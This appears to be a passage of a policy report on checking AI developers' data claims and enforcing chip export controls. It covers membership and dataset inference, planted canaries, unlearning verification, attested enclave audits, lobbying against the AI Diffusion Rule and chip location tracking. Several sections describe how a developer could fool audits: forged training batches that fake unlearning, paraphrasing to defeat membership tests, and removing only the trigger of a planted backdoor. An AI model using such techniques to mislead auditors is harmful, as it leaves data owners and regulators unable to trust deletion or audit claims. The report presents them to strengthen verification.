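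A cryptographic proof could in principle replace these statistical tests while keeping the data secret. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that proving a whole training run takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. In their narrower scheme, the developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. Proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The auditor learns how well the model performs, but not which data produced that performance.

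### Membership inference and false accusations

The hospital is unlikely to see a transcript and may only be able to query the finished model. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular record was in its training data. In the simplest version, the auditor measures how well the model predicts the record and flags it if the prediction is suspiciously good.

Even a low false-positive rate can make most accusations wrong. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, and a developer trained on 100 of them. A test that catches half of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 50 correct accusations and 99 false ones. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the false accusations to about 10. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for judging these tests at false-positive rates that low,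 and found that most earlier tests performed poorly by that standard.

The false-positive rate is also very difficult to measure. The auditor would have to train the same model many times without the document and count how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this for a commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the usual substitutes are unsound. For example, an auditor might estimate the rate from articles published after the model's training ended, but the model may predict those worse simply because they describe later events.

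Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and nearly called him Leo Osborne. A model that had not been trained on the books would still predict the published text better than the Leo Osborne version, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia and reviews.

Near-copies can also lead a tester to conclude wrongly that a model was trained on a particular text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained 128 versions of a language model on different selections of news articles. They set a standard test for identifying training data so that it wrongly flagged 1% of articles the model hadn't seen. When the model had seen a near-copy, such as another newspaper's edit of the same agency story, the test flagged 99.7% of the unseen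 originals. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining barely helped.

The test was still very good at detecting whether a model had been trained on *some* version of an article. That may be enough if a contract forbids using the content in any form, but not if the developer could have licensed the story from another newspaper. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how an accused company might discredit the auditor in court by running the same test on similar records it had never used.

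### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many records. The auditor compares the suspect collection with a similar one that the model was definitely not trained on, and tests whether the model performs better on the suspect collection by more than chance would explain. This suits the hospital better than testing one note at a time.

Recent results on language models are mixed. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, where random guessing would get about half. Accuracy varied widely between the methods. In a controlled test with 2,000 documents per collection, standard dataset inference was right 28 times out of 32, and a version that generates its own comparison texts was right 12 times. The third method, which checks whether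 showing the model related examples makes it less confident, flagged every collection as training data, including all those the models hadn't trained on.

The standard method did well because it had a proper comparison set. When the comparison texts differed in some other way, the results wrongly indicated training. Most data owners think of setting aside a comparison set too late, but the hospital could do so by keeping back 2,000 randomly chosen notes before it sends the rest. Private notes are copied less widely than news stories, so the hospital's result should be more reliable than a newspaper's.

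A developer that expects a test can still weaken it by rewriting the text before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, trained models on paraphrased text. Nine membership tests performed much worse on these models, although the models had kept the underlying knowledge. They conclude that such tests are not enough on their own in a copyright dispute. They note that a US court ruled in 2025 on Anthropic's use of books based on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

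### Codes planted in advance

Data owners can get much stronger evidence by planting something random in the data before they share it. Suppose the hospital draws up a list of 1,000 nine-digit codes, picks one by lot and puts it in an invented patient's note. This planted code is a canary. If the hospital later suspects the cloud company, it ranks all 1,000 codes by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the note, the planted code is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so

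chance of a false accusation ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of codes and the hospital accuses the company only if the planted code comes in the top k. With k = 10 and N = 1,000, the chance is at most 1%. The hospital doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. It does need the model's scores for each code, and it must not let the planted code spread to other documents that the developer might collect. By using a different code for each recipient, it could also find out whose copy the developer used.

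Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The owner can watermark its text by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key, which leaves detectable traces in a model even if only 5% of its training text is watermarked. Or the owner can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Data owners who did not prepare for an audit may still find usable identifiers in their data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares identifiers already in a collection with similar, newly generated ones.

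These tests can show that a developer used the data, but not that it didn't. The model may have seen the canary once without memorising it, or the developer may have filtered out odd-looking notes and trained on the rest. *Natural Identifiers* therefore treats a negative result as inconclusive. To prove that it did not use someone's data, a company has to provide a complete and checkable account of what it did use, and the tests for added data are the weakest part of such an account.

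### Deleting a file and changing a model

A company that says "We have removed your data" may mean that it erased the stored files, which is what a certificate of deletion usually covers. Or it may mean that it removed the data's influence from a model it trained, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning leaves the stored files in place. If the company only erases the files, the model stays the same, and *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) warns that people may still be able to extract fragments of the data from it with indirect questions.

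The most thorough way to unlearn a record is to discard the model and train a new one without that record. Doing this for every deletion request is too expensive. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing its data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. A request to delete one record then requires retraining only one of the models, or about 5% of the total training. But 100 requests spread at random would affect nearly every part, so the saving disappears unless requests are rare. Most proposed methods for large language models instead adjust the existing weights to approximate what retraining would have produced.

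*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that comparing the adjusted model with one that never saw the record can't prove that the record's influence is gone. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and each step follows the average effect of a batch of records. A batch of two records that would move a certain weight by 3 and by 1 has an average effect of 2, the same as a batch of two records that would each move it by 2. The same weights can therefore arise with or without a particular record.

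A company could exploit this to avoid unlearning altogether. In its training log, it would replace each batch that included the hospital's note with one that leaves the note out but produces nearly the same change to the model. It could then present the altered log as evidence that it had retrained without the note, when it hadn't changed the model at all. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, drawing random batches from the other records and keeping the best match. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights were almost identical to the originals. Larger batches made the forgery closer because averages over more records vary less.

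"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's weights nor a sequence of its checkpoints can establish that a company has unlearned a record. The company can only offer evidence about the procedure it used, and outsiders must be able to audit that procedure.

Researchers disagree about how easily a company could get away with a forged log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that current forgeries don't match the original training closely enough, so a careful verifier can easily detect them. Choi and colleagues' fixed data order probably offers better protection, because a developer committed to an order can't choose substitute batches. An honest retraining without the note would have a new seed, a new order and noticeably different weights. But the developer could still add the note back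 without declaring it, and such a small addition is hard to detect, so the method protects a large collection much better than a single record.

### What an unlearning proof proves

Several schemes use cryptography to prove that a company followed an agreed unlearning procedure. In a typical one, the company commits to its data, shows that the data no longer includes the record to be unlearned, and proves that it trained the model on the remaining data. This is evidence that the company ran the procedure, but it doesn't show that the model has lost everything it learned from the record.

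*ZK-APEX* (2025) points out that a company could retrain its model as claimed but choose batches that imitate the deleted record's effect. The proof of retraining would be valid, but the model would still contain the information. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two published versions of this trick. The computation required is another obstacle. *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) reports that proving even moderate-scale training takes orders of magnitude more computing resources than proving that a model answered a question correctly.

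Data owners can also test the model's behaviour. In one method, the owner alters some records before training so that a secret trigger makes the model respond oddly. If the trigger still works after a deletion request, the company hasn't unlearned those records. According to *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024), such schemes generally cover only a small set of records the owner prepared in advance. A company could also remove only the trigger. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted existing checks into two types and designed a way to pass each type while retaining the information.

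The main worry with language models is that a company will train a model to avoid a subject and then claim the model has forgotten it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) criticises current audits for looking mostly at a model's answers, and measures how much information about the deleted data remains inside the model. Models that retained more of this information were easier to attack. A little further training can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, found no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes hidden knowledge from knowledge that has been removed.

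Testing claims of deletion may require planning before training begins. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that store what they learn from each source in a part that the developer can switch off. With the part for Harry Potter switched off, a model relearned the books at about the same rate as one that had never seen them. This is much better evidence of forgetting than a refusal to answer. But the developer can presumably switch the part back on unless it has been deleted, and the authority would have to confirm the deletion.

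Proving deletion can also conflict with protecting privacy, because a test that shows the hospital its notes are gone may show others whose notes were there. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods, and none did all four things required: forget the data, keep the model useful, conceal whose data had been in it, and produce evidence that an owner could check. The paper's solution gives auditors a clear signal inside the model that is hidden from the public. However, auditors who rely on private access have to be sure that the company has connected them to the right model.

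### Audits inside attested hardware

A company could show the auditor a clean model and sell its customers another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use remote attestation to prevent this. The audit takes place in an enclave, similar to the encrypted virtual machines described earlier:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a report that both sides can check.
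3. The company encrypts its model with the enclave's key, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs the score, together with hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
5. The signed result goes into a public log.

Customers can later connect to an enclave that loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log, so they know their answers come from the audited model. The company never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, which should help two parties that don't trust each other.

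The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's servers. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on similar processors without one and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor. (Schnabl and colleagues give the second ratio as 21.7, but that matches the ratio between the processor without an enclave and the graphics processor.) Speed matters more than price. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, so an audit that needs a million tokens would take more than six days, compared with about 80 minutes on the graphics processor.

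Most of this overhead comes from not using AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of about five times with protected AI chips, though Asad and Grunseid's later test suggests it could now be far smaller. The prototype's compressed model was also less accurate than the full version, answering 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly compared with 58.9%, so a compressed model's score is only approximate evidence about the full model.

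The signature proves which test the enclave ran on which model, but not that the test was good. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was Amazon, the owner of the servers. Repeating the audit on several makers' hardware would make the score more reliable, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model and the test questions.

Attested audits would work well with canaries. The hospital could send its 1,000 codes to the enclave and have them ranked there, so the developer wouldn't learn which code to filter out of its next model. The hospital would also know which model had produced the ranking.

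Hardware could also sign records of training. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system for Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 that measures a job's inputs, program and output and signs those measurements. This could catch the small additions that memorisation tests miss, provided the system measures everything that goes into the model. For older equipment, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that keeps the model and the checking program in a protected processor, which sends the heavy calculations to ordinary AI chips and repeats a random share of them as a check. In both systems, the developer owns the machines and could attack them physically.

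### Copies kept elsewhere

All of this evidence concerns a particular model, machine or log, so it cannot rule out a copy kept elsewhere. The hospital's 10,000 notes take up about 20 megabytes, and an employee could have copied them to a memory stick on the day they arrived. The company could then erase its main copy, retrain its model on attested hardware and pass every test described here. Each signed report would be true even though the memory stick still held the notes.

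No test can rule out a hidden copy of the notes. An inspector can prove a breach by finding a copy, but can search only the places they know about. A hidden copy may be detected if someone trains a model on the notes and the hospital can check that model for the canary it planted in them. If the holder only reads the notes, or uses the model in private, the hospital has nothing to test.

If a hidden copy is worth $1 million to its holder and the authority has a 2% chance of finding it, the earlier deterrence condition requires that the holder lose more than $50 million if caught. A confidential reporting line for staff would probably raise the chance of detection more than another technical check would.

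It is better not to hand over a readable copy at all. The hospital could encrypt its notes with a key that exists only inside an enclave running an agreed program. The company could then use the notes for the agreed purpose without holding them in readable form, and destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless. This still depends on the hardware being secure and on the program not leaking the notes in its results. It also doesn't protect data that companies already hold.

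| Claim | Best available evidence | What the authority has to trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| We trained on this data and nothing else | Fixed data order, checkpoints and re-run segments | Its own copy of the hardware, and its tests | Small additions |
| We did not use your data | A complete training record, with no sign of canaries | That the record is complete | A negative test is inconclusive |
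| We erased the stored copy | Certificate, logs and inspection | Mostly the company | Copies elsewhere |
| We removed its influence from the model | Proof of retraining without the data | The committed data, and the proof system or hardware | Cost, and batches that imitate the deleted data |
| We audited the real model | Signed result from an enclave | The hardware maker | A poor test, or customers who use another model |

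## How companies and host states resist

These checks all require cooperation. A chip maker has to sign the software, a data centre has to open its records, and a host government has to let the inspectors in. Any of them could cheat, but they can also refuse in public or persuade politicians to drop the rule.

### Why intermediaries object

Suppose two data centres in Johor each rent 1,000 H100s to a restricted company for about $17.5 million a year. One follows the November rule and closes the account. The other accepts a form that hides its customer's Chinese parent, keeps the money, and may take on the customer the first turned away. The first has lost revenue, still has to pay its compliance staff, and now competes with a rival that can afford to undercut it. If the rival does take on that customer, the authority has gained nothing, because the same companies are using the same number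 of chips.

The honest operator could ask for stricter checks on its rival or for repeal of the rule. It may prefer repeal if it doubts that the authority has enough inspectors, so weak checking can turn law-abiding firms against a rule. Operators that profited from not asking questions resist stricter checking, since they lose money only when the checks start to work. Honest operators may also resist it if it exposes their customer lists or costs them more than they were losing to cheats.

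A data centre's operator also answers to the host government, which issues its permits and may have its own confidentiality laws. That government may resent a foreign agency telling local companies which customers to refuse, even if the companies don't much mind.

Open opposition, unlike evasion, carries no risk of a fine. A smuggler has to weigh the profit from a sale against the risk of punishment, but a company that lobbies successfully can make the same sale lawfully.

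### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely barred from buying them. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and several EU members, faced national limits on imports, with larger allowances for data centres that met US security conditions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced AI models.

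The argument for requiring licences worldwide was that if only exports to Malaysia needed one, smugglers could set up a shell company in another country. BIS presented the exemptions for trusted buyers as a way to spread the technology through "secure ecosystems".

Nvidia and Oracle attacked the AI Diffusion Rule immediately, and the European Commission objected that it treated some member states worse than others. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, allies and industry leaders argued that the rule could make American companies less competitive and hold back innovation. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. However, Anthropic, an AI developer that uses chips but doesn't sell them, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened.

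In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce them. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, quotes the Bureau's complaint that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Bureau issued three guidance documents at the same time but no replacement rule.

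The old rule then stayed on the books for another 18 months. Some of its provisions had restated earlier guidance, and Morrison Foerster say it was unclear which of those provisions still applied. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the formal rescission came only with the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026.

Opponents of the Diffusion Rule won less than it first seemed, because most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which were all in the rule's middle tier, now need licences anyway. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology policy, that smugglers will now move on to "Bhutan or Nepal or somewhere else". He wants the US government at least to know about any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of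 dollars, wherever the buyer is. That would restore much of the rule's reach without its national limits. McGuire served in the administration that wrote the rule, so he is hardly neutral, but the problem he describes is real. Geography may limit it somewhat, since thousands of AI servers would be harder to explain in Bhutan than in Johor.

Lobbying continued to work after the rule was gone. In early December 2025, Jensen Huang told President Trump and several Republican senators that restricting Nvidia's sales to China would only benefit firms such as Huawei. The same day, Bloomberg reported that Congress planned to drop limits on chip sales from the annual defence bill, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025). Six senators responded with a bill requiring the government to refuse licences for more powerful chips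 for at least 30 months. But the administration soon allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* recounts.

The Commerce Department has approved about 880,000 less advanced chips for Chinese buyers, roughly six times the central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. An authority worried about the total number of chips reaching China should therefore watch lobbying as closely as smuggling.

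### The argument about backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US limits. Washington had agreed earlier that month to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and the Chip Security Act had proposed such features in May.

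Nvidia replied a few days later that its chips had "no backdoors", "no kill switches" and "no spyware", and shouldn't have them. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone else turn it off. Nvidia argued that building either into a chip would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. It distinguished both from software that the customer controls.

Nvidia's trade associations also asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 for a full review of technical feasibility before any law on tracking, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that rushing into unproven features could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

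The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that a ping measures only how long a signal takes and can't switch off a chip or read what the chip is working on. The Fund also rejected comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that had a built-in way for the US government to read messages. It noted that the bill allowed other evidence, such as an on-site audit, for data centres that keep their machines off the internet.

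The Fund is right about pings but overstates the bill's effect when it claims the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. A company could still add a kill switch, or the government could ask for one under another law.

Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that later controls will go further. Researchers have proposed chips that nearly stop working when a licence expires, and a data centre in Jakarta can't easily tell whether a future update will do more than answer pings. The Fund also tells buyers that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion. That may reassure a customer who fears the US government, but the seller would decide what counts as credible.

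Cost is a much weaker objection. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That would total at most $12.5 million a year, about the price of 400 H100s.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but under questioning in Congress in December 2026 he accepted that some chips had reached China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". He also told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips.

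On 30 November, the day before Huang's first session with lawmakers, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls this a major policy shift. Nvidia also backed a law that would give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. It may have decided that if it had to follow the rule, its competitors should too.

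The new checks may be weaker than they sound. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, but CafeF reports that the signed readings go to an Nvidia server. Nvidia's own statement, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, describes a tool that lets customers verify their products "for BIS audits", which better fits TechCrunch's account. If TechCrunch is right, the evidence stays with the customer until an auditor asks for it.

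Nvidia also changed its plans for a chief compliance officer. It first said the officer would report to a board committee, but a week later said the officer would report to both Huang and the board. Access to the board would still give the officer some independence, but less than under the original plan.

### What Malaysia and Singapore will do

Singapore distinguishes between helping the United States and enforcing American law. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports that a minister said in February 2025 that the country has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that companies there should take them into account.

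Part of Singapore's difficulty is that most of the chips billed to customers there are shipped elsewhere. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, but goods delivered there made up less than 1%. Singapore's customs officers can't inspect a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if a Singapore company bought it.

Singapore can still prosecute people who lie in these deals. In February 2025 it charged three people with fraud, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. They had allegedly named Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have gone elsewhere. Such charges rely on Singapore's own law, so the government can act against suspected smugglers without accepting that American rules apply on its territory.

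Prime Minister Lawrence Wong kept to the same position after the November rule. The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reports that he offered to facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore. He was more worried about local companies and data centres that need chips for their own use. A week later he said the two governments were working out a way for America to "do its own enforcement". The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* also reports him complaining that Singapore had asked the US for information and not received all of it.

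Malaysia's government has promised more but seems to know less about its data centres. It has had special requirements for exporting or transhipping American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. They will have to declare only chips under US export controls. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, so officials may not have these powers by 17 February, when operators already serving restricted companies need US licences.

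Electricity figures would help expose undeclared chips, but identifying the users will be harder. Johari's ministry had no details about the operators' Chinese customers, and an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post said most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

Johari told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He wants Washington to supply a list of buyers. He had earlier said that he hadn't seen documents showing that data centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that the government couldn't "simply accuse" them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). At the end of November, Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were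 ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia.

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a confrontation. Data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports the bank CIMB's worst-case estimate that the rule could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is modest for an economy that recently grew by 5.5% in a year. The Bureau has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and these could do far more economic damage, depending on which goods they covered.

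This threat is difficult to use because it is hard to tell a government that tolerates evasion from one that can't see it. A government may also prefer not to know, since it then keeps the investment and has nothing to report. The Bureau could find out by giving Malaysia the buyer list and seeing whether officials visit the companies on it. If they didn't, they could no longer blame a lack of information. Washington may be holding some records back to protect its criminal investigations, but it can't reasonably punish a country for failing to act on information that country never had.

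### When two governments give opposite orders

Some governments go further and make it illegal for a company to cooperate with a foreign authority. In China, US officials can't visit a factory to see how it uses American goods unless the commerce ministry arranges the visit. Since 2021, China's Data Security Law has also required official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A company that breaks this rule can be fined and, in serious cases, lose its business licence.

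Washington has had some success in getting foreign governments to stop delaying end-use checks. In October 2022 the Bureau announced that it could tighten controls on companies whose governments prevented these checks, a policy described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. If a government did not allow a check within 60 days, the Bureau would put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it could move the company to the Entity List. By December China had allowed enough checks for the Bureau to clear about 25 companies. Russia had not, and the Bureau moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

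The difference is probably that Chinese companies still hoped to buy ordinary American goods, while Russia, already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, had little hope of doing so. The same threat would do little to get inspectors into a Chinese data centre full of smuggled chips, because the United States already refuses to sell it more chips.

China also warns companies in other countries. In May 2025 the Bureau issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who implemented or helped implement the US measures could be breaking Chinese law (SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*). A Malaysian data centre choosing between suppliers could therefore face a legal threat from either country. After the November 2026 rule, China threatened unspecified countermeasures,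 according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

Europe and the United States have a similar conflict over data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires an American cloud company to hand over data it controls when a US court validly orders it to, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order isn't enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Unless the company has another lawful ground for the transfer, it has to disobey either the court or the GDPR. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

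When a US court orders a company to make a data transfer that European law forbids, the company will probably obey whichever government is more likely to notice disobedience and can do it more harm. The US court will notice a refusal immediately, while a European regulator may never hear about the transfer. Quietly complying with the American order can therefore be safer, even though the European fine could be enormous.

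A German case shows how much more a company can have at stake in the United States than with a sanctioned customer. An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including those on Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with Bank Melli Iran, a bank under US sanctions. The bank paid Telekom about €2,000 a month, while Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that companies had to obey the EU regulation even if no American official had ordered them to act, but that national courts should consider whether enforcing it would cost a company too much. The regulation doesn't cover chip export controls, but companies would face much the same incentives if it did.

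Strict checks are more likely than weak ones to cause conflicts like these. A data centre may break a secrecy law by sending customers' ownership records abroad, but not by signing a general promise to behave well. The outside auditor suggested earlier for customer lists could reduce the problem if it operated in the host country. Customers can encrypt stored files and keep the key themselves, so the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. As with confidential computing, this makes the company less useful to an authority, even one with a good reason to ask.

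### Whether controls drive buyers to rivals

Nvidia and its allies argue that American controls push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei. There is little sign of this outside China so far. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but the government distanced itself from the plan almost immediately. Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, may have bought about twelve times that many Nvidia chips. Malaysia's approved investment rose by 21% in the first nine months of 2026, but this was before the November rule, so it doesn't show how investors will respond to the rule.

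However, buyers outside China aren't entirely free to switch to Huawei's chips. Huawei has had trouble making enough for China alone, and American guidance discourages other countries from using its Ascend chips. The lack of switching may therefore partly reflect American pressure.

Many companies in China have worked hard to keep using American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at two-fifths. On these estimates, the controls sent much Chinese demand to data-centre owners in places like Johor.

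The new rule may strengthen the industry's argument. If it ended all overseas renting, China's other sources would have to grow by nearly half to fill the gap in the Institute's forecast. Investors seem to have expected domestic chipmakers to benefit. The day after the announcement, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%. Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%. This suggests that investors didn't regard Chinese chips as an equal replacement, though one day's share prices reflect only investors' guesses about the future.

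Some of the shift is also Beijing's choice. After the dispute over Nvidia's H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, although Washington was willing to allow sales. Fear of hidden tracking was at least part of the official reason, which supports the industry's point about trust. But China had been funding its own chip industry long before that, and nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have grown without the controls. Part of the growth in Chinese chips also came from evading the controls. McGuire told ChinaTalk that China illicitly got TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make millions of chips.

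Most of this evidence concerns bans on selling or renting chips. There is much less evidence that checks on permitted sales drive customers away. Some operators chose Fleet Intelligence while it was still optional, so they evidently accept monitoring that helps them run their own machines. They may object to having to run it for a foreign government's auditors.
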